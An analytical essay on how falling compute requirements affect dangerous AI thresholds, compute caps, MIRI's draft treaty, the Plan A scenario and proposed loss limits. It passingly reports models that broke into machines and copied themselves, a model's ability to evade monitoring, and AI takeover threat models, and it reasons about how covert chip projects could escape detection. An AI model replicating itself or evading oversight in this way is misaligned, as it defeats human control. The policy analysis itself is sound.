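The loss record can't be used to measure a catch-up rate, because bigger training runs lower a model's loss just as better methods do. Loss also doesn't capture the gains from post-training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan raises the same problem in the article where he published Anthropic's loss record. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. That might explain why OpenAI's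 loss record bends while broader measures of capability don't.

Anthropic's disclosure is more useful here because it concerns compute. Most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, according to backslashN, and many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute. This is good evidence of frontier progress, but it doesn't give a yearly rate. If Nesov is right that the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed about threefold, that would be threefold catch-up in less than a year, at a company that already had the models.

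### Converting a gap into years

If the compute needed to meet a threshold falls by a factor r each year, a floor F reaches a budget B after

years = log(F ÷ B) ÷ log(r).

For example, a floor of 10^26 FLOP is 400 times the 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP that sixteen H100s can do in a year. If the floor falls 20× a year, the gap closes in two years, because 20 × 20 = 400.

| Assumed floor | Gap to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Years at 3× | Years at 20× | Years at 60× |
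|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 12-fold | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 400-fold | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 40,000-fold | 9.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

These floors are illustrative. The first is in the range of the models that broke into vulnerable machines and copied themselves, the second is close to the estimate for accelerating AI research, and the third is the guess for superintelligence. The central guess for weapons assistance, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take 4.0, 1.5 and 1.1 years.

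The table gives the date when a group with sixteen chips could start a run that lasts a year. The group might do better to wait. At 20× a year, a run that would take twelve months if it started today would take 18 days if it started next year.

The times are slightly shorter if the budget is measured in dollars rather than computation, because chips get cheaper. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, which raises a rate of 3× a year to 3.9× and shortens the 5.5 years to 4.4.

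### When the threshold matters more than the rate

A cost floor that falls 3× a year takes 2.1 years to drop by a factor of ten. At 20× a year this takes nine months, and at 60× under seven months. The floor for superintelligence is 100 times higher than the floor for accelerated AI research, so it reaches any given cost 4.2 years later at the slowest rate, but only 1.1 years later at the fastest.

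Across the whole table, the threshold and the rate change the wait by about the same factor. Going from the lowest floor to the highest makes the wait 4.3 times as long at any rate, and going from 60× a year to 3× makes it 3.7 times as long for any floor. But if the true rate is between 20× and 60×, its exact value changes the wait by a factor of at most 1.4, so the threshold matters much more. The rate matters most to someone who has already settled on a threshold. For a floor of 10^26 FLOP, the wait is 8.6 years at the low end of Scher's interval (2× a year) and 1.1 years at the high end (200×).

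How fast the floor falls doesn't matter for a threshold that is already within the budget. For example, the floor for mass persuasion is at most about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than sixteen H100s can do in a year.

### Why one rate may not fit every threshold

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so followers have no model to learn from and no proof that a particular approach works. Until somebody builds one, its cost floor can fall only as fast as the leading developers improve their methods.

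Suppose a leading company can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP. (Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27.) If frontier progress is 3× a year, a floor of 10^28 FLOP comes within the company's reach after 2.1 years. If catch-up progress of 20× a year then begins, closing the remaining 4,000-fold gap takes another 2.8 years. The total is 4.9 years, compared with 3.5 in the table. If AI researchers sped up frontier progress, the first stage would be shorter.

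The rate also depends on the skill. If data accounts for most of the gains, progress should be fastest in skills where companies buy or generate a lot of data, such as programming and mathematics. In Magic's tests, its model's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics problems. Nobody has published a similar figure for helping a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying, and a rate taken from a general index may be too high for that skill.

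No rate this fast can last long either. At 60× a year, a floor of 10^26 FLOP would fall below 2 × 10^8 FLOP within a decade, which an H100 can do in less than a microsecond. The fast columns are therefore more believable for gaps that close in a year or two.

### Whether a compute cap would slow the decline

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the fall in the cost floors. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the strongest version of this effect, in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If compute grew half as fast, a rate of 20× a year would eventually fall to about 4.5× (the square root of 20). At that rate, closing a 400-fold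 gap would take four years instead of two. If experiment compute stopped growing, progress would slow gradually.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The length of task a model could complete grew with training compute at a similar rate in both, as they expected. This supports their assumption about how compute affects ability, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments. They say their model's assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Adding research labour to the model weakens the effect of a compute cap, since AI researchers could partly replace the missing chips.

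Past discoveries suggest a weaker effect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But this count treats all innovations as equally valuable, and the ones a cap would have prevented may have been worth more.

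One such case is the 2022 discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Byrnes points out that finding the mistake took many very large training runs, and correcting it hardly mattered until models were huge. A strict cap might therefore have delayed the correction by years. Epoch AI attributes most of the measured gain since the older designs to this correction and the switch to Transformers.

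A cap also reduces the value of a known method. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a year's new methods are worth about 3.3 times the compute if the company also triples its training run, and 2.5 times if it doesn't. A 400-fold gap would take 5.0 years to close at the first rate and 6.5 years at the second. Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with the one just before it, and training runs don't grow much between the two.

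Methods that help only in enormous runs are little use to a group with sixteen chips, so preventing their discovery does less to keep the cost floor from falling than to slow the leading companies. Such a group needs methods that work at around 10^23 FLOP, and researchers can test those at that size. Magic says it turned to efficiency because it doesn't have 100,000 chips, and its larger run was only about ten times the size of the run that matched DeepSeek.

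A cap would have more effect on capability thresholds that nobody has reached. If it prevented the first superintelligence, later developers would have no such model to learn from, and the cost floor would keep falling at the slower frontier rate. For an ability that downloadable models already have, a cap comes too late to prevent this kind of learning, because anyone can keep using those models to generate training data.

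## What each threshold implies for compute limits and the length of a pause

Two detailed plans for delaying superintelligence differ by a factor of about 30,000 in how many hidden chips they could tolerate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) think their Plan A, announced in July as part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would probably survive a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the difference comes from how much compute each plan assumes a dangerous system would need.

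### The treaty's limits on training

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which their draft treaty defines as an AI system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show inspectors the training code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, although the commentary on this article of the treaty mentions only reporting. Smaller runs would have no oversight. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10^24 FLOP.

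The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a level they thought was safe with the methods of the time and that left some room for methods to improve. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what countries already had and made them scrap dozens of warships. The lower limit is about what sixteen H100s can do in a week, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

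A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is 10,000 times lower than the rough guess for a superintelligence (10^28 FLOP), 100 times lower than the estimate for accelerating AI research, and 20 times lower than the central guess for weapons assistance. Although the treaty names superintelligence as the danger, its limit fits the weapons threshold better. If the central guess for weapons assistance is ten times too high, which would not be surprising, training a model that helps weapons developers would take only twice the compute the limit allows.

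Scher and colleagues stop so early for much the same reason as Barnett. Once a model can automate much of AI research, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A treaty that avoids the intrusive inspections this requires has to prevent anyone from building automated researchers, so its limit must be some way below 10^26 FLOP.

### Why sixteen chips

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows partly from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a prohibited run, even with 8-bit arithmetic, which makes the run possible but impractical. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

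The other consideration is what governments could find. Scher and colleagues think the search gets much harder as clusters get smaller:

| Cluster size (H100s) | How hard it is to find | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Under 100 | Possibly quite difficult | Under 1.6 × 10^24 |

The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 15 months to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the central guess for weapons assistance, and more than six years to reach 10^26. If governments could reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100s but not 1,000, they could therefore keep a newcomer from training a model that accelerates AI research, but might miss a newcomer training one that helps with weapons.

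A sixteen-chip limit is looser for a group that starts from an existing model. Sixteen chips need two years to break the 10^24 limit but could break the 10^23 limit on further training in 73 days. Scher and colleagues say the chip limit may have to fall to eight, but that would only double these times. If downloadable models are already close to a dangerous capability, the treaty's chip rule delays a determined group by months.

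### Why the treaty also bans research

A compute limit works only until someone finds a much better way to use the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. If the compute needed fell 20-fold each year, the limit would be less than one H100 after one year. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary consumer computers.

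Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. A steady decline in the compute needed gives governments time to lower the limits, but a sudden drop might not. The draft lets the head of the technical body tighten limits immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency, but this helps only if the body learns of the discovery that caused the drop.

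Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research aimed at more capable AI, as well as research that would make the treaty harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also spot the results of secret research when a developer asked to use an unfamiliar method. Magic's efficient base model, for example, matched a leading Chinese base model using about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well within the range that the treaty allows with supervision. Without its list of approved methods, the treaty would have permitted that run.

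How long the treaty could last depends more on the research ban than on the exact training limit. If research kept cutting the compute floors by 3× a year, the floor for weapons assistance would fall to 10^24 FLOP in 2.7 years and the floor for accelerated AI research in 4.2 years. At 20× a year, the floors would reach that level in 1.0 and 1.5 years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. But monitoring chips would only weakly enforce the research ban, because about half of the important innovations behind recent models needed no more than eight H100s.

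### The covert project in Plan A

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. They then build more capable systems slowly, under supervision, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and AI research and development uses about half of them.

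The obvious way to cheat is to hide chips before the agreement begins. The scenario's supporting analysis estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world total is 200 million H100-equivalents, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million.

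The median diversion is three times the covert project's 500,000 in the scenario because that figure doesn't account for later detection. A larger hidden stock needs more buildings, electricity and staff, so inspectors are more likely to find some or all of it. A project that survives for years will therefore probably be smaller than the median diversion. The forecasters think other countries would very likely detect even a project of 500,000, though they are less sure of this.

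Only a government or a very large company could afford such a project. Epoch AI puts the price-performance of an H100 at 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, so 500,000 H100s cost about $22 billion. The treaty's sixteen H100s cost about $500,000.

### What the hidden chips could train

In a year at 50% utilisation, the covert project could perform

500,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP,

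or nearly 8,000 times the treaty's limit for a single run.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 500,000 | 67 minutes | 5 days | 15 months |
| 1.5 million | 22 minutes | 37 hours | 5 months |
| 2.8 million | 12 minutes | 20 hours | 3 months |

If models became dangerous just above 10^24 FLOP, the covert project could train one in little more than an hour. It could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the estimated compute needed to accelerate AI research, every five days. Plan A therefore can't stop a covert project from building AI that can assist with weapons or accelerate AI research. The plan makes sense only if the danger it is meant to prevent requires far more compute than assumed in the treaty, or if a covert system is dangerous only when it is more capable than everyone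 else's.

Even 10^28 FLOP leaves little margin. The guess for superintelligence is for 2026 methods, and the scenario's pause begins around 2030. If the methods of leading developers improved threefold each year until then, the cost would fall to

10^28 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

which 500,000 H100s could do in six days. Someone who believes both the guess and that rate should not expect Plan A to hold until 2040. Its forecasters must think that a superintelligence needs much more compute than this, or that a small project would take a long time to work out how to build one.

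### Whether a small project would be slow

The forecasters' main argument is about research speed. Compute drives much of AI progress, and the covert project would have only about a two-hundredth of the chips that openly operating developers use for research and development. Under the square-root formula for research, a project with the same labour and a two-hundredth of the compute moves at

√(1/200) ≈ 1/14

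of their pace. The scenario's pause begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so this project would need about 14 years to do the remaining work. That agrees with the scenario, in which a covert project seems to reach superintelligence around 2044.

With 1.5 million chips, the same formula gives about eight years, and the covert project would finish around 2038, before everyone else. Detection therefore matters a great deal, because a project that kept the whole median diversion might finish first. The formula is only a rough guide. It could overestimate the covert project's speed, since the project's AI researchers would also have to run on its limited supply of chips, or underestimate it, since the project could read everything that other developers publish.

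Plan A tries to reduce the second problem by getting most of its progress from bigger training runs, because methods spread more easily than chips. When companies improve their methods, regulators would steer them towards improvements that are hard for a covert project to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks or techniques that work only in very large runs. Publishing everything also gives companies less reason to race for discoveries, since they couldn't keep the profits.

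But researchers have published most of the important advances so far anyway, including the Transformer. If someone discovered a method that needed only modest hardware, publication would make it available to every covert project and let people upgrade the open-weight models they already had. Plan A takes this risk because it would make research visible, while the treaty would restrict research to avoid the risk, despite the drawbacks.

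### More chips or fewer

Plan A would leave the world with an enormous stock of chips that companies aren't allowed to use for the most dangerous research. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this stock "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly switch those chips to automated AI research. A variant of the plan would restrict the supply of chips and let research continue more slowly. One of its supporters guesses that this would gain 15 to 30 years.

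Governments could go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One of Plan A's forecasters thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would have only 1/2,000 of the 2029 chip stock in Plan A. But in a world that had given up large-scale computing, the same project might be the leading AI developer, with years to improve its methods by a factor of ten or a hundred.

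A project in that world would also find it harder to use what it built. If a covert superintelligence needed robots, factories or drones to gain power, they would be conspicuous where nobody else had them, whereas in Plan A they might look like ordinary industry. But a weapon that a few people can make in a laboratory would be just as hard to notice in either world, so for that kind of danger, a smaller stock of hidden chips is better whatever everyone else owns.

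### The exchange over Anthropic's disclosure

On December 5, 2026, the day after Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its recent models had taken, the forum user backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A lets companies publish their methods on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN suggested that if leading models need less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough or close to it.

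Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. His example was Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier version of Anthropic's most capable public model. If it was one of the exceptions and needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and new methods have cut the requirement about threefold, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, thought the news made covert projects easier than Plan A's forecasters had modelled, so the pause could not last as long.

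Nesov's point is right, but his example matters less to Plan A than to plans concerned with smaller clusters. A project with 500,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in five days and 3 × 10^26 in two weeks. It could train a model like Fable either way, so the disclosure doesn't change what Plan A must tolerate. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight months for the smaller run and almost two years for the larger. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters down to about that size, so one more threefold improvement could bring such a run within reach of smaller clusters that might escape detection.

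2001zhaozhao's point affects Plan A. If Anthropic's recent gains came mainly from better methods, a covert project might need fewer chips to make progress than the forecasters assumed, and under Plan A it would get other developers' methods for free. The disclosure is only moderate evidence for this, because it reports the compute used for the final models but not for the experiments behind them. A company with a huge research budget might find efficient methods that a project with 500,000 chips would not.

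### What legal thresholds are for

Current law uses compute thresholds for a different purpose, which is to decide which developers should face extra scrutiny or controls. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier AI developers, uses 10^26, as did the American executive order of 2023 and the AI Diffusion Framework. None of these rules treats a model just below its threshold as safe or bans a model just above it.

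Legislators can therefore set a threshold by looking at which developers are likely to be above it. The European figure happens to be half the central guess for weapons assistance, but that isn't evidence that the EU has found the point where danger begins. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American figure, so it no longer covers much of what it was meant to cover. A developer that finds better methods can fall below a threshold without making its models weaker.

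Fixed thresholds also cover more models as companies spend more. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Another forecast puts the count at the end of 2028 at 103 to 306 models above the European threshold and 45 to 148 above the American one (90% intervals). If regulators instead covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, the number would be steadier, at about 14 to 16 new models a year.

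That moving threshold would suit a regulator with limited staff but would be a poor basis for a ban. Suppose the largest run grows from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP while methods become three times as efficient. The threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls to a third of what it was. A ban has to lower its threshold as that compute requirement falls, even if it then covers more models.

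### Limits on loss

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and would not go past a limit until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

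The big advantage of a loss limit over a compute limit is that better training methods don't raise the capability it allows. Under a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP, a better method allows a more capable model than before. Under a loss limit, it only lets the developer reach the limit with less compute. Developers can also use smaller runs to forecast the loss of a large one, so they could usually tell beforehand whether it would cross the limit.

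Models might reach the proposed limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured how fast loss fell in OpenAI's record. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the rate before February 2026, but under five months at the rate since then. At the faster rate, a model would cross the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, so a small error in measuring loss could eliminate most of the warning time.

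Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that measurement is already a problem for a shared limit on loss. Companies usually report loss per token, and Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. A rule that stopped training once loss per token fell below 0.8 would stop only the second model. Companies could measure loss per character instead, but they would still have to agree on the test text, and OpenAI uses its own private code.

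Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. The first is that loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, compared with o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

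Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "Z" appeared, which would make its loss worse. They think a loss limit would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing progress.

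The third drawback is that companies might respond with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on pre-training alone could therefore make the next model less safe, even if it slowed progress overall.

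### Limits on capability and on research compute

Kaplan would measure three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer than loss to the thresholds that matter, and the third is essentially the threshold for AI research automation. But a developer can measure them only after completing at least a good part of the model's training, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce a rough estimate of the research speed-up.

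Limiting the compute used for research would act earlier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would disclose how they divide their chips, independent auditors would check the figures, and each company would then move chips from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

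In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. Cutting this to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of about four and, under the square-root formula, roughly halve the pace of progress. If the explosion were otherwise a year away, this would delay it by about a year. Auditors would need access to allocation data that METR didn't get at Anthropic. However, Anthropic has reported some figures itself and plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations.

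All these limits apply only to companies that agree to them and let others check. A group running a downloaded model has no loss to report, and a covert project would report nothing. Pacing can delay the first superintelligence or the first fully automated AI researcher, because leading companies are likely to build them, but it does almost nothing about a weapons model that someone else already has.

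### How long restraint would have to last

A pause can be temporary if people use the time to remove the danger. Larsen and Dean don't think one year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to establish something more durable, such as Plan A or the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Plan A needs about ten years for research on safety and verification. Its forecasters expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring technology will make them confident that no covert project exists.

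Scher and colleagues set no end date for the restrictions. They would lift them once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse. They don't expect a short pause to be enough, because researchers could not safely test an alignment solution on a system capable of taking over, and might not get a second attempt if the solution failed.

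How long a pause can last also depends on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. These are estimates of how long others would take to reach today's frontier, so it could take longer for someone else to build a superintelligence.

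Weapons assistance needs a different kind of restraint because alignment research would not make a published model less useful to someone who wants a weapon. A delay helps if society builds defences before the capability spreads. Protection against replication also depends on defences, but people would have to maintain them indefinitely because weights and attack methods will keep improving. For AI research, the timing of the restraint matters most. Governments can limit training for a few years and then lift the limit, but once a model can do the research by itself, they would have to watch for hidden copies for as long as such a model remained dangerous.

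| Threshold | Who could reach it | What governments would have to monitor | Temporary or permanent restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful help to weapons developers | Leading companies now; perhaps a group with 1,000 H100s in 15 months; anyone with a few chips once a qualifying model's weights are public | Publication and theft of weights; fine-tuning, even on small clusters | Temporary for threats that defences can contain; permanent for any that they can't |
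| Autonomous replication | For copying, anyone with a suitable open-weight model and chip; for survival against opposition, perhaps leading companies | Rented servers, payment accounts and hacked devices; release of stronger weights | Delaying the release of weights can be temporary; defence has to be permanent |
| AI research automation | Companies and governments with tens of thousands of chips | Training, experiments and the running of models on large clusters | Temporary if it begins before full automation and oversight catches up; otherwise open-ended |
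| Superintelligence | Nobody yet; leading companies first, then perhaps a state with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips | Large training runs, chip production, hidden data centres and research into more efficient methods | Temporary only if researchers learn to control such a system; otherwise permanent |
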